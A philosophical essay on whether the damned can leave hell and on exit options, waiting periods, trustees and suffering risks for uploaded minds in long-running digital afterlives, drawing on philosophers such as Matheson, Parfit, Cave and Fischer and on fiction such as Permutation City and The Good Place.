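Philosophers of religion have debated whether people are really free to leave a place if they cannot want to leave it. On the traditional Christian view, the damned stay in hell forever, which is hard to reconcile with a perfectly good God. In 2005 the philosophers Andrei Buckareff and Allen Plug proposed that the damned may leave hell for heaven at any time, because God is like a loving parent who would always take a child back. Matheson (2013) describes and criticizes this proposal in *Escaping Heaven*. In Buckareff and Plug's account, hell is for people who do not want to spend eternity with God, and its residents cause their own misery. Some may never leave, because they don't see how much they would gain.

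Buckareff and Plug say that freedom to leave requires more than logical possibility. It is logically possible for Joe, who is unfit, to run a marathon, but he still can't run one. If he knows how to make iced tea and has the ingredients in his kitchen, however, he can make it, whether or not he ever does. They call this psychological possibility, and they think the damned can leave hell in this sense.

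Matheson replies that the same reasoning would give heaven an open door, since a loving parent also lets grown children leave home. Yet heaven is supposed to be the greatest conceivable place, and he thinks nobody who had experienced it could even imagine leaving. The blessed are like a different Joe, who has tried iced tea many times and always hated it, so that making himself a glass is no longer a possibility for him. So heaven has no open door, and neither does hell, unless someone can explain why God would treat the two differently.

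One possible answer is that the blessed stay freely because their earlier choices formed their characters. Matheson tests this with the case of Barry, who freely gets drunk and then drives over a child. Barry is responsible because he chose to drink, but he does not hit the child freely. Similarly, past choices might make people responsible for staying in heaven without making them free to leave. Matheson also applies this to the damned. If their characters have set, offering them heaven is like endlessly offering tea to the Joe who hates it, and "a genuine offer is one that the recipient is actually able to accept".

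Buckareff and Plug (2015), in *Escaping hell but not heaven*, call the threat to their view illusory. Luck (2015), in *Escaping Heaven and Hell*, also argues that Matheson's reasoning is unsound. Ani (2022), in *Considering escaping hell*, explains Luck's two answers. The more ingenious is that God might make heaven very slightly worse than the greatest possible place, so that people could leave although nobody would. The other is that a loving God need not treat heaven and hell alike. For example, a mother going shopping might let her children choose between the shop and a playground next door. It seems perfectly fair for her to let a child who gets bored in the shop move to the playground, but to let nobody leave the playground until she comes to sign them out.

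Ani agrees that heaven and hell can have different rules but dislikes the example. God's presence is supposed to make heaven good, but in the example the mother is in the shop, so the children in the playground might miss her and want to leave. He prefers to compare heaven and hell to rich and poor countries. Citizens of a rich country can often enter a poor one without a visa, while citizens of the poor country need one to enter the rich one, because the two governments have different things to gain and lose.

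For an upload, the most important detail in Luck's story is that the mother comes back. Locking children in a playground for an hour is reasonable because they know that somebody will fetch them. A host that locked its residents into a pleasant simulation forever could not justify itself this way or guarantee that the simulation would stay pleasant.

Matheson's requirement also needs adjusting before it applies to uploads. Suppose two women both say that leaving their simulation is unthinkable. Ruth loves her life, but would reconsider if she were miserable for a century. The host has edited Clara so that no amount of misery would ever make her consider leaving. Only Ruth has an exit, although neither woman has ever thought about using one. To have an exit, an upload must be capable of coming to want to leave if its life turns bad, but it does not have to want to leave now or even find the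 idea tempting. By this test the blessed in heaven are not prisoners, but a soul in hell would be one if its character were so fixed that suffering could not make it want to leave.

Apathy can also prevent someone from using an option to end their existence. Elina would die if she did nothing, but an upload normally continues unless it acts. Someone too listless to make a request might therefore exist for thousands of years without wanting to. A host could instead continue each resident only on request, but then a resident who missed the date, or had a bad week when it came, would die. It seems safer to keep people running by default and ask them regularly whether they want to go on.

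### How long people would stay

Suppose that every year an upload has the same chance, p, of using its exit. Its chance of staying for n years is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an upload has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of choosing to end its existence, it will stay for 10,000 years on average. Its chance of staying for 100,000 years is about 0.005%. That chance keeps falling towards zero as time passes, so every such upload eventually leaves. The same is true of Nagel's weekly choice of whether to live another week. If he had a one in a million chance of declining each time, he would live for about another 19,000 years on average.

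A constant yearly chance of asking to die would explain why everybody in the heaven of Julian Barnes's chapter "The Dream" eventually does so. The Tablet's *Endless questions* (2016) describes the residents as "very soon bored to distraction", though they take thousands of years to choose death. The staff of such a heaven could never be sure from their records that everybody eventually asks to die, because the records would show only that everyone who arrived long enough ago had done so, and a more recent arrival might never ask.

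For an upload to have any chance of staying for ever, its yearly chance of leaving must shrink fast enough. If the chances in successive years are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, all less than 1, its chance of never leaving is:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × ...

If p is the chance that an upload ends its existence in a given year, having stayed until then, the chance that it never does so is the product of 1 − p over all years. This product is greater than zero only if the yearly chances have a finite sum, because 1 − p is never larger than e⁻ᵖ. The product is therefore never larger than e raised to minus the sum of the chances, which makes it zero when the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the chances after some year add up to less than 1, so an upload that gets that far has a chance greater than zero of never ending its existence.

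Suppose the chance of leaving in year t is 1/(t + 1)², which gives 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second and 1/16 in the third. The chance of staying for n years is then:

(n + 2) / (2n + 2)

Suppose that an upload which still exists has a 1/4 chance of choosing to end its existence in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. Its chance of surviving is 3/4 after one year and 2/3 after two, and approaches one half, so about half of all such uploads would stay for ever. If the yearly chances fell more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of staying for ever would be zero, and about one upload in 100,001 would last 100,000 years.

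So if uploads keep using the option to leave, their lives will be long but not endless. The uploads with an even chance of staying forever have that chance because their yearly likelihood of leaving falls almost to zero. By its thousandth year, each has only about one chance in a million of leaving that year. We can't tell from these figures whether the uploads have become more contented with age, like Ruth, or lost the ability to want to leave, like Clara. A host that boasted about how few residents left would need to show which had happened.

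The chance of leaving also depends on how easy it is to act on an impulse. Suppose a happy upload has one day in a million so terrible that it would leave if it could do so at once. With an immediate exit, it would last about 2,700 years on average, however much it enjoyed the rest of its life. If it could leave only after wanting to for a year, and only one impulse in a hundred lasted that long, the average would rise to about 270,000 years. Over such long periods, the rules for using an exit could shorten a life as much as boredom does.

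### The case against an easy exit

New uploads in Egan's *Permutation City* can use a "bale-out" option that ends their existence. Most are copies of people who were old or dying and had run out of medical treatments, but 15% of them still bale out, usually within minutes of waking. Copies of young, healthy people who were only curious always bale out. These copies lose less by ending their existence, because a person with their memories and plans is still alive outside. But decisions made within minutes look more like the result of shock than of settled judgement, and some of the 15% might have been glad to be alive a month later.

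Paul Durham, one of the novel's main characters, is experimenting on copies of himself, and they keep baling out. He responds to this problem by removing the option from the next copy, which wakes to find that it is a prisoner of the man whose memories it shares. A mandatory one-month wait would have been much better, because it would have given the copy time to get over the shock and still let it bale out afterwards.

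It is also harder to know when to give up on a life with no fixed end. A mortal with five bleak years left knows roughly what she would lose by dying now, but an upload can never rule out that its life will improve in the next thousand years and stay good for ever. Pereira and Timmerman point out that people who refuse immortality risk missing out on infinite goodness, and someone could make the same argument against an upload ending its life. One reason to distrust this argument is that it would forbid an upload to die as long as it had any chance of recovery, however small the chance and however long it had been miserable. Still, the possibility of recovery does justify asking an upload to try other remedies first.

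Other people may put pressure on an upload to stay. According to TV Guide, the main tension in the finale of *The Good Place* comes from the characters trying to say goodbye to each other. Chidi is ready to leave before Eleanor, who loves him, is ready to let him go. She tries to change his mind by taking him to cities he once loved, then accepts that she is keeping him there for her own sake. The living could feel the same about an upload. Nairn and Bhargava describe the "second loss" that mourners may suffer when a dead person's digital remains disappear. Those remains are only things like messages and recordings, whereas an upload's daughter would lose her father himself for a second time. She deserves notice and a chance to say goodbye, but she should not be able to stop him from leaving.

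Pressure to leave may be harder to detect. In *Upload*, living relatives usually pay for the dead. The poorest residents get two gigabytes of data a month, which they can use up just by thinking. They then freeze until somebody pays for more. A father who knows that his upkeep is consuming his daughter's savings might ask for deletion out of guilt. The host could instead offer to run him more slowly, which would reduce the bill without ending his life.

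The host may have money at stake too. A host that charges by the month loses income whenever a resident leaves, while one that took a single advance payment for perpetual care saves money. Neither kind of host should judge whether a resident's request is sincere.

Leaving is also irreversible, whereas someone who stays another month by mistake can still leave afterward. This is a good reason for a delay if the month is bearable. An upload in agony is in a different position, and a host that makes it wait should at least offer to relieve the pain.

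### Waiting periods, pauses and advance instructions

In *The Good Place*, nobody has to wait before going through the door that ends their existence. The A.V. Club's *The Good Place goes through one last door* describes a homely bench near the door for people who are still deciding. Jason says he is ready to go, but then waits nearby for an immense time to give his partner, Janet, a necklace he had mislaid. Tahani finishes everything on her list and prepares to leave, then decides to train as a designer of afterlives. She turned out to want something useful to do, which she might never have discovered if she had hurried. But the bench is optional, and someone in sudden despair would walk straight past it, so an upload's exit probably needs a compulsory wait, after which the upload has to ask again.

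The effect of a wait depends on whose clock measures it:

| Running speed | How long a one-day outside wait lasts for the upload | How long a 30-day wait for the upload lasts outside |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 day | 30 days |
| 1,000 times normal | about 2 years 9 months | about 43 minutes |
| 1,000,000 times normal | about 2,700 years | about 2.6 seconds |

A one-day legal waiting period designed for human patients could mean years of misery for an upload that runs fast. The host could also turn a short wait into a very long one by raising the upload's speed. The law should therefore measure the wait in subjective time and require an independent record of how fast the upload is running. But 30 subjective days might pass within an hour of ordinary time, leaving the upload's family little chance to visit. The simplest solution is to run the upload at normal speed for those 30 days, if it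 agrees, which would give it time to change its mind and its family time to visit.

Pausing an upload would give the people outside more time. They could spend ten years looking for a way to repair its capacity for enjoyment, and it would not suffer during the wait. However, a pause would not show whether its despair was temporary, because it would wake in the same mood in which it had stopped. A pause suits someone who is waiting for a particular remedy. It could be worse than useless for someone who wants to escape from a host, since a paused upload cannot object to anything and the host decides when to wake it. The frozen residents in *Upload* feel nothing, but they have no say in when they start again or in what condition.

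From the upload's point of view, a pause would be as good as ending its existence if nobody ever woke it. A pause would also be reversible, which may appeal to people who aren't sure they want to be gone for good. But somebody else would decide whether to reverse it, so an upload that accepted an indefinite pause would be trusting the good intentions of everyone who might control its file in the future.

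An upload may become unable to ask for its existence to end. Advance instructions address this problem, which waiting periods and pauses cannot solve. While the upload is well, it could appoint a trustee to visit every century and ask in private whether it wants to go on. Before asking, the trustee could arrange to suspend any recent edits to the upload's mood, so that a host could not use them to get the answer it wanted. If the upload was too apathetic to reply, the trustee could arrange treatment and ask again.

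An instruction that orders deletion outright is harder to defend. Suppose the historian whose small edits turned her from history to puzzles had ordered a trustee to delete her if that happened. Her later self enjoys the puzzles and wants to carry on, so following the order would kill someone who wants to live. If she can understand the question and says no, her answer should prevail, provided nobody has tampered with it. If she is plainly suffering and can no longer form a view, the old instruction may be the best evidence of what she would have wanted.

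## The risk of entering an existence that might not end

The best time to arrange an exit and a trustee is before uploading, when a person can still refuse. An article in the New Statesman describes an elixir of life that has irreversible effects and makes suicide impossible. In Reason's *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?*, Ronald Bailey adds permanent youth, good health and every future upgrade to the offer, but the person still can never decide to die. Bailey would have accepted without hesitation before he read the book he was reviewing, by the philosopher Stephen Cave. Afterwards he wanted more time to think, though he would still happily take a much longer life.

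Someone considering a digital afterlife may not know whether they will be able to end it. A host might promise an exit and later disable it, or go bankrupt and sell its machines to a buyer who made no such promise. The person must therefore decide whether to enter an existence that might not end, when nobody can say how likely that is.

### Choosing a life nobody has lived

In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death* (2020), Gorman accepts that some people might escape boredom forever, but denies that anyone can be confident of being one of them. Everyday boredom is often misleading. A woman who watches *The Wizard of Oz* five times in a row may be sick of it, but in a few months she may notice the camerawork or the symbolism and enjoy it again. After a hundred viewings, though, the film may have nothing left that she would care to notice. Gorman fears that an immortal could become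 bored with life as a whole because it, too, had nothing left that they would care to notice.

An immortal person would avoid tedium if infinitely many pursuits suited her, if one pursuit never ran out, or if she could forget old pursuits and return to them. Gorman's best example of a pursuit that never runs out is trying to paint the best picture one has ever painted. Each success sets a higher target, and the painter can keep changing her subject and technique. But she may no longer care after 5,000 years, and wanting to care isn't enough, just as it wouldn't be for a bored immortal who took up the oboe. No one can learn in a mortal lifetime whether they have the necessary traits, so Gorman thinks it irrational to be confident about either taking an elixir of immortality or refusing it.

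Ulatowski (2019), in *What Is It Like To Be Immortal?*, goes further, arguing that mortals cannot even conceive of an immortal's experience because it would differ from ours in kind, not only in degree. He borrows from Thomas Nagel, who argued that people can't know what it is like to be a bat because nothing in human experience resembles finding one's way by echoes. Couples planning a child have at least a rough idea of what awaits them, but Ulatowski thinks mortals have no such idea of immortality, because people choose partners and careers knowing that their time is short.

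Ulatowski's argument treats living for ever as if a person could feel it. Two uploads with the same memories might wake on the same morning, not knowing that their host will delete one in fifty years and run the other for ever. Their mornings would feel exactly alike. Believing that one will live for ever might well change how life feels, but mortals can believe it too, and many religious people do. The immortal Ulatowski describes can also die, by jumping off the Empire State Building or by skipping the elixir it needs every 300 years, so it lacks the permanence he relies on.

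He is right that the remote future of a very long life is hard to imagine. One of his examples is a child who hopes to become a lawyer and ends up managing a fast-food restaurant. The child could not have foreseen this, but could still have had good reason to want to grow up.

If nobody can judge an endless life in advance, refusing one is also a choice made in ignorance. A dying woman can't treat refusal as the cautious option, since her brain will decay and she will probably never get another offer. But if she refuses a life she would have loved, she won't suffer, although Williams would count the loss as a misfortune. If she accepts a life she comes to hate and cannot leave, she will have to live through all of it. With a working exit, she would have to endure it only until she realised her mistake and left. Her ignorance is therefore a reason for entering if the exit is secure and refusing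 otherwise.

She might also wait for evidence. If her brain were preserved intact, she could ask a trustee to run it only after other uploads had lived in the same simulation for 10,000 subjective years. At 1,000 times normal speed, this would take ten years outside the simulation. But somebody else would have to go first, and the host could edit what they reported. Even an honest report from the year 10,000 would show little about what life would be like in the year 10 million.

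### What Cave and Fischer disagree about

*Should You Choose to Live Forever?* (2023) is a debate between Cave and Fischer. Cave argues that anyone who hopes to live for ever faces a series of dilemmas, because endless life threatens the individual with boredom and loss of meaning, and society with overpopulation and injustice. He illustrates the danger of endless delay in *Interview with Stephen Cave (author and philosopher)* with a girl, Nellie, who dreams of becoming a paediatrician but prefers video games to schoolwork. If she is immortal, she can start medical school at any time and still be a doctor for infinitely long.

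Fischer defends a radically longer life, but not one that is impossible to end, and he attaches conditions even to that. *To live or to die?* (Baltazar Martinez, 2023) reports that Fischer would choose to go on living if he still had good health and a good environment. According to a blog's summary of the debate, *Should You Choose to Live Forever? (Stephen Cave and John Martin Fischer)*, Cave objects that Fischer's list of conditions is too long and that people have a poor record of meeting them. Fischer replies that the difficulty of meeting them doesn't show that a very long life would always be bad.

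In *How Long Should We Live?*, from The Examined Life, Cave complains that philosophers such as Fischer show only that a happy immortality is possible in theory, as if everybody had infinite resources for changing careers and hobbies. He would rather ask what people would need in practice for a life of 150 years to go well. He also thinks nobody could keep a stable identity or set of values through infinite time, but admits this is speculation and that he doesn't know whether the problem would begin after a thousand years or a million.

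Fischer and Cave therefore disagree much less about compelled immortality than their opposing titles suggest, since neither recommends it. They disagree about very long lives that people can end, and uploading would change that dispute. Uploads need hardware and electricity instead of farmland, so overpopulation would be a different problem, and they would not fall ill in the ordinary way. But an upload's health and surroundings would depend on its host, so Fischer's conditions would become conditions on the host's conduct. Cave's doubt about whether people would meet those conditions would then be harder to answer, because an upload could do so little about the host's conduct.

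### A model of good and bad years

A simple model with invented figures illustrates how much an exit matters. In the model, an upload is always in either a good state or a bad one. As with the bouts of boredom considered earlier, the good state lasts 10,000 years on average and the bad state ten, so only about 0.1% of the upload's time is bad. But the bad years keep adding up, to about 1,000 after a million years and about a million after a billion years.

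If bad spells never end, an upload can expect only 10,000 good years in total, and the share of its life that is bad rises towards 100%.

If the upload can leave, and does so at an average rate of once per year of bad time, its expected total of bad time is one year. This is true whether or not the bad spells would have ended on their own, because its chance of leaving depends only on how much bad time it lives through.

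| Case | Expected bad time in 100,000 years | Expected bad time in 1,000,000 years | Over endless time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spells last ten years, no exit | about 100 years | about 1,000 years | grows without limit |
| Spells never lift, no exit | about 90,000 years | about 990,000 years | grows without limit |
| Either kind of spell, with an exit | about 1 year | about 1 year | 1 year |

If bad spells do lift, an upload that leaves may lose many good years. About ten in eleven spells will end with the upload leaving and only one in eleven with its recovery. It can then expect about 11,000 good years, although most of those who leave would have recovered within a decade or so and enjoyed thousands more. A more patient upload, which left at a rate of once per hundred years of bad time, could expect about 110,000 good years and 100 bad ones. That is 99,000 more good years for 99 more bad ones,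 which looks like an excellent trade. But an upload in its first bad spell would not know whether such spells lift, and if they never do, patience adds the same 99 bad years and no good ones.

A small chance that the exit fails can outweigh everything else. Suppose bad spells never end and one upload in 1,000 has an exit that doesn't work. After a million years, the uploads with working exits will have had about one bad year each, and the others about 990,000. The average is about 991 bad years per upload, nearly all of them lived by the uploads with broken exits. A host would do far more good by finding and repairing the broken exit than by slightly improving life for the other 999.

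The model counts bad years but does not measure how bad they are. It also keeps the rates fixed, although people might grow more contented with age or less able to recover. It assumes that an upload in a bad state can still want to leave, which severe apathy might prevent. It also treats each upload's misfortunes as independent of the others', although a cruel or bankrupt host could put all its residents in a bad state on the same day.

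### The oyster and the potatoes

The good years in the model may also be only barely good. *Oysters and Experience Machines* (Kraut, 2017) explains how the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a person who enjoys a million years of knowledge, love and virtue with an oyster-like creature that has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart concluded that the creature would have the better life if it lived long enough, and eventually a life a million times better.

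Kraut considers four ways to resist this conclusion. One is that an oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts, so the good it has now and the good it has later never add up to more good for it. This defence doesn't work for an ordinary upload, which remembers yesterday and looks forward to tomorrow, though it might work for one in a very short loop that kept forgetting everything. Another is that faint pleasure stops being good for the oyster once it has had enough. A third is that each extra year might be worth less than the last, so that the total approaches a limit.

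Kraut prefers to say that some goods are of a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of a lower good. Writing many C papers doesn't make someone a better student than one who writes a few A papers. He thinks people know this about the best things in life from experiencing them, and he sees no need for further explanation.

Derek Parfit had reached a similar view in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. He imagines choosing between two futures. The Century of Ecstasy is a hundred years of life of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, nothing bad ever happens, but the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Each day of the eternity has the same small value, so anyone who simply adds up the value of the days must prefer it. Parfit would choose the century, and thinks many people would agree.

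Parfit also saw a problem with this choice. Mozart and muzak seem to belong to different categories, but Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down. If a much longer life always makes up for slightly worse music, a series of small steps leads from the century to the Drab Eternity. To avoid this, one must claim that at some step no amount of extra life could make up for a slight loss of quality. Parfit found such a claim hard to defend, and he wrote that a related view about whole populations sometimes seemed to him crazy.

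Even if the century of ecstasy is better in Parfit's example, Fischer's admirers would still want to know how it compares with a very good eternity, a question raised in a University of Maryland lecture handout. Kraut's appeal to higher goods, such as Mozart's music, doesn't settle this question, because the eternity would contain plenty of them too. A host could therefore use Parfit's example to show that mere survival in its simulation is not enough, but the example can't show that every endless life is worse than a short one.

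*The Neutrality of Life* argues that being alive is not good in itself. If it were, then either very long lives with no pleasure, knowledge or satisfied desire would be better than good human lives, or very short lives of nothing but suffering would be worth living. Both are hard to accept. If this is right, a host can't justify keeping an apathetic resident running by claiming that existence itself benefits her.

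### Giving priority to suffering

Philosophers who give priority to preventing suffering judge these lives differently. The strictest hold that no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering. They would reject the upload's life in the model because of its one bad year in a thousand, but the same reasoning would count against almost every mortal life. On a milder view, only severe suffering has this priority, so someone could accept occasional boredom for the sake of a happy life but should not risk even one century of torture.

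Parfit also thought that preventing great suffering could not rank wholly below preserving the best things in life. He set the problem aside because nobody in the futures he was comparing suffered greatly. Someone choosing a digital afterlife can't assume that nobody will suffer greatly under its host.

People who reject McTaggart's conclusion should also be careful about how they add up boredom. If no amount of faint pleasure can outweigh a rich human life, perhaps no amount of faint boredom can be worse than a year of torture. It would be odd to accept the first claim and reject the second without explaining why good and bad experiences differ.

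But they may differ. Suppose extra happy years lose value as they accumulate, so that a life can never contain more than 10,000 units of good, while each bad year always counts as −1. If one year in 1,000 is bad, then after ten million years the bad will total 10,000 units and cancel all the good. After that, the life as a whole will be bad and keep getting worse. Limiting the value of happiness is one way to avoid preferring the oyster, but without a matching limit on misery it makes almost any endless life a bad one.

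### Comparing infinite totals

Without an exit, an upload in the model can expect infinitely many good years and infinitely many bad ones, so subtracting the bad from the good gives no definite answer. Although it has about 1,000 good years for every bad year, one could pair each good year with a different bad one and never run out of either.

Infinite totals also complicate ordinary choices. In *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life*, Gorman (2022) describes an immortal who asks her lover to commit to her for the rest of time. The lover is willing but wants to spend 2,000 years on something else first, since they will have infinitely many years together either way. Gorman thinks the lover is right, and that such reasoning would be very foreign to human life.

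The lover's answer looks less convincing if one compares running totals. On any date after those 2,000 years, a couple who had committed at once would have had 2,000 more years together than a couple who had waited. Comparing running totals won't settle every case, since which of two lives has the higher total might keep changing, but it settles this one because the couple who waited never catches up.

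If a host left a resident in misery for 2,000 years before helping her, the same method would show that she never made up the loss. Her running total would stay lower than if the host had helped her at once. Without this comparison, the host could excuse the delay by saying that she still had infinitely many good years ahead, as many as with immediate help. The average quality of her life would not count against the host either, because a finite bad period does not change the average over an endless life.

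Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In the 2020 paper, Gorman notes that a 3% chance of an infinitely bad outcome is infinitely bad in expectation, while a 97% chance of an infinitely good one is infinitely good. An offer that carries both chances has no definite expected value. Changing the odds to 50% each would make no difference, though most people would say it should make a great deal.

*A Fatal Flip* describes a starker gamble, in which a fair coin gives a person healthy immortality if it lands heads and kills them instantly if it lands tails. The expected value seems infinite, but the author suspects that almost nobody would accept. Refusing need not be irrational. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) proved that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, implying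 that we should risk arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for an enormous prize. It may be timid, implying that we should give up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

A reckless theory could require a healthy woman to give up a good mortal life for a one-in-a-billion chance of a happy eternity, or to refuse an excellent digital afterlife because of a one-in-a-billion chance of endless misery. Since the alternative theories are all unattractive too, it seems unwise to let the choice depend on infinite sums. A working exit makes those sums much easier to avoid, because in the model it reduces the comparison to about 11,000 good years against one bad year. Infinities return only if the exit might fail, so the chance of failure deserves more attention than any estimate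 of how happy eternity would be.

### From one bored upload to a suffering risk

A single upload that tires of its existence suffers a personal misfortune, whereas a suffering risk involves suffering on a very large scale or of very long duration. A digital afterlife could produce both quickly. Suppose a billion uploads run at 1,000 times normal speed for one century of outside time, so that each lives through 100,000 subjective years. If bad spells last ten years, as in the model, each upload will have about 100 bad years, for a total of 100 billion. If the spells never end and nobody can leave, the total is about 90 trillion. Even if all of the roughly 117 billion people ever born had reached eighty, they would together have lived for about nine trillion years.

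This could happen without anyone intending it. A host might copy a popular simulation millions of times before anyone had lived in it for long, or keep it running because electricity was cheap and nobody was responsible for turning it off. An indifferent host is in some ways more worrying than a greedy one, because a greedy host has to notice whether its customers are still paying.

Writers on suffering risks have mostly been concerned with worse things than boredom. In a 2017 paper on superintelligence, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor defined a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far, so even 90 trillion years of mild tedium would not qualify. The public seems to have similar priorities. In a survey by Thornton and colleagues, respondents worried more about mental abuse or torture in a digital existence than about loss of meaning.

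*A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes tedium more seriously. It scores each life on pleasure and meaning. A present-day life scores 0.58, while a future life with almost no pain but very little meaning scores 0.41. Over a quadrillion future lives, the loss comes to 170 trillion units. These scores give meaning a 60% weight, and someone who cared only about pleasure would score the same future life at 0.95. A life that scores 0.41 is still good, so the essay describes an enormous loss of value, not enormous suffering. Preventing suffering and preventing such a loss are both reasonable aims, but they can require different actions, since a host could prevent suffering by sedating everyone and the loss of value would remain.

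It is sensible to give tedium much less weight than torture when someone has to choose which to prevent. But ignoring tedium altogether would be a mistake, because mild tedium may get worse in someone who can't leave. If only 1% of those 100 billion bad years involved despair, that would still be a billion years of despair. Tedium is also easier to overlook than torture. A host that monitored its residents for agony might miss one who had wanted for 5,000 years to stop existing and had given up asking.

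### Safeguards for hosts

One way to avoid the risk is not to create such minds. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He worried that this research would create a vast amount of new suffering before anyone understood it. Such a ban would leave no uploads for careless hosts to mistreat, but it would also let people die who might have had good digital lives. That loss is easier to justify for a few decades than forever, especially if dying people can have their brains preserved in the meantime.

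In 2014, Anders Sandberg proposed that researchers, given their uncertainty, should assume that a brain emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, a host could not dismiss an upload's complaint of boredom as the output of a program. The rule is less helpful for an upload that has changed greatly from the original brain, as any upload would after 10,000 years.

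Neither proposal limits how long a bad state can last before someone discovers it. A host could do that by tying an upload's speed to the frequency of independent inspections:

longest unchecked period = running speed × outside time between inspections

If an upload ran at 1,000 times normal speed, weekly inspections would leave it unchecked for about nineteen subjective years at a time. To keep that gap below thirty subjective days, the host could run it at no more than about four times normal speed. Uploads that wanted to live faster would need faster inspectors, who would probably have to be uploads themselves and would then need protection from the host too.

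A host could also begin with a few volunteers and admit more people only as the first ones reported back, to limit how many people a bad design would harm. The volunteers would bear a greater risk than later entrants, so they would have the strongest claim to a tested exit, and the test should include a search for forgotten backups.

The hardest case is a simulation that outlasts everyone who understood it. With its own power supply, automatic repairs and spare machines, it might keep running long after its host had collapsed, however miserable its residents were. One remedy is to make the machines pause unless independent trustees renew their permission at regular intervals. If the trustees died or lost contact, contented residents would be paused along with miserable ones, and might never wake. A host should therefore explain the arrangement before people upload, and let them decide how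 long contact can be lost before the simulation pauses.
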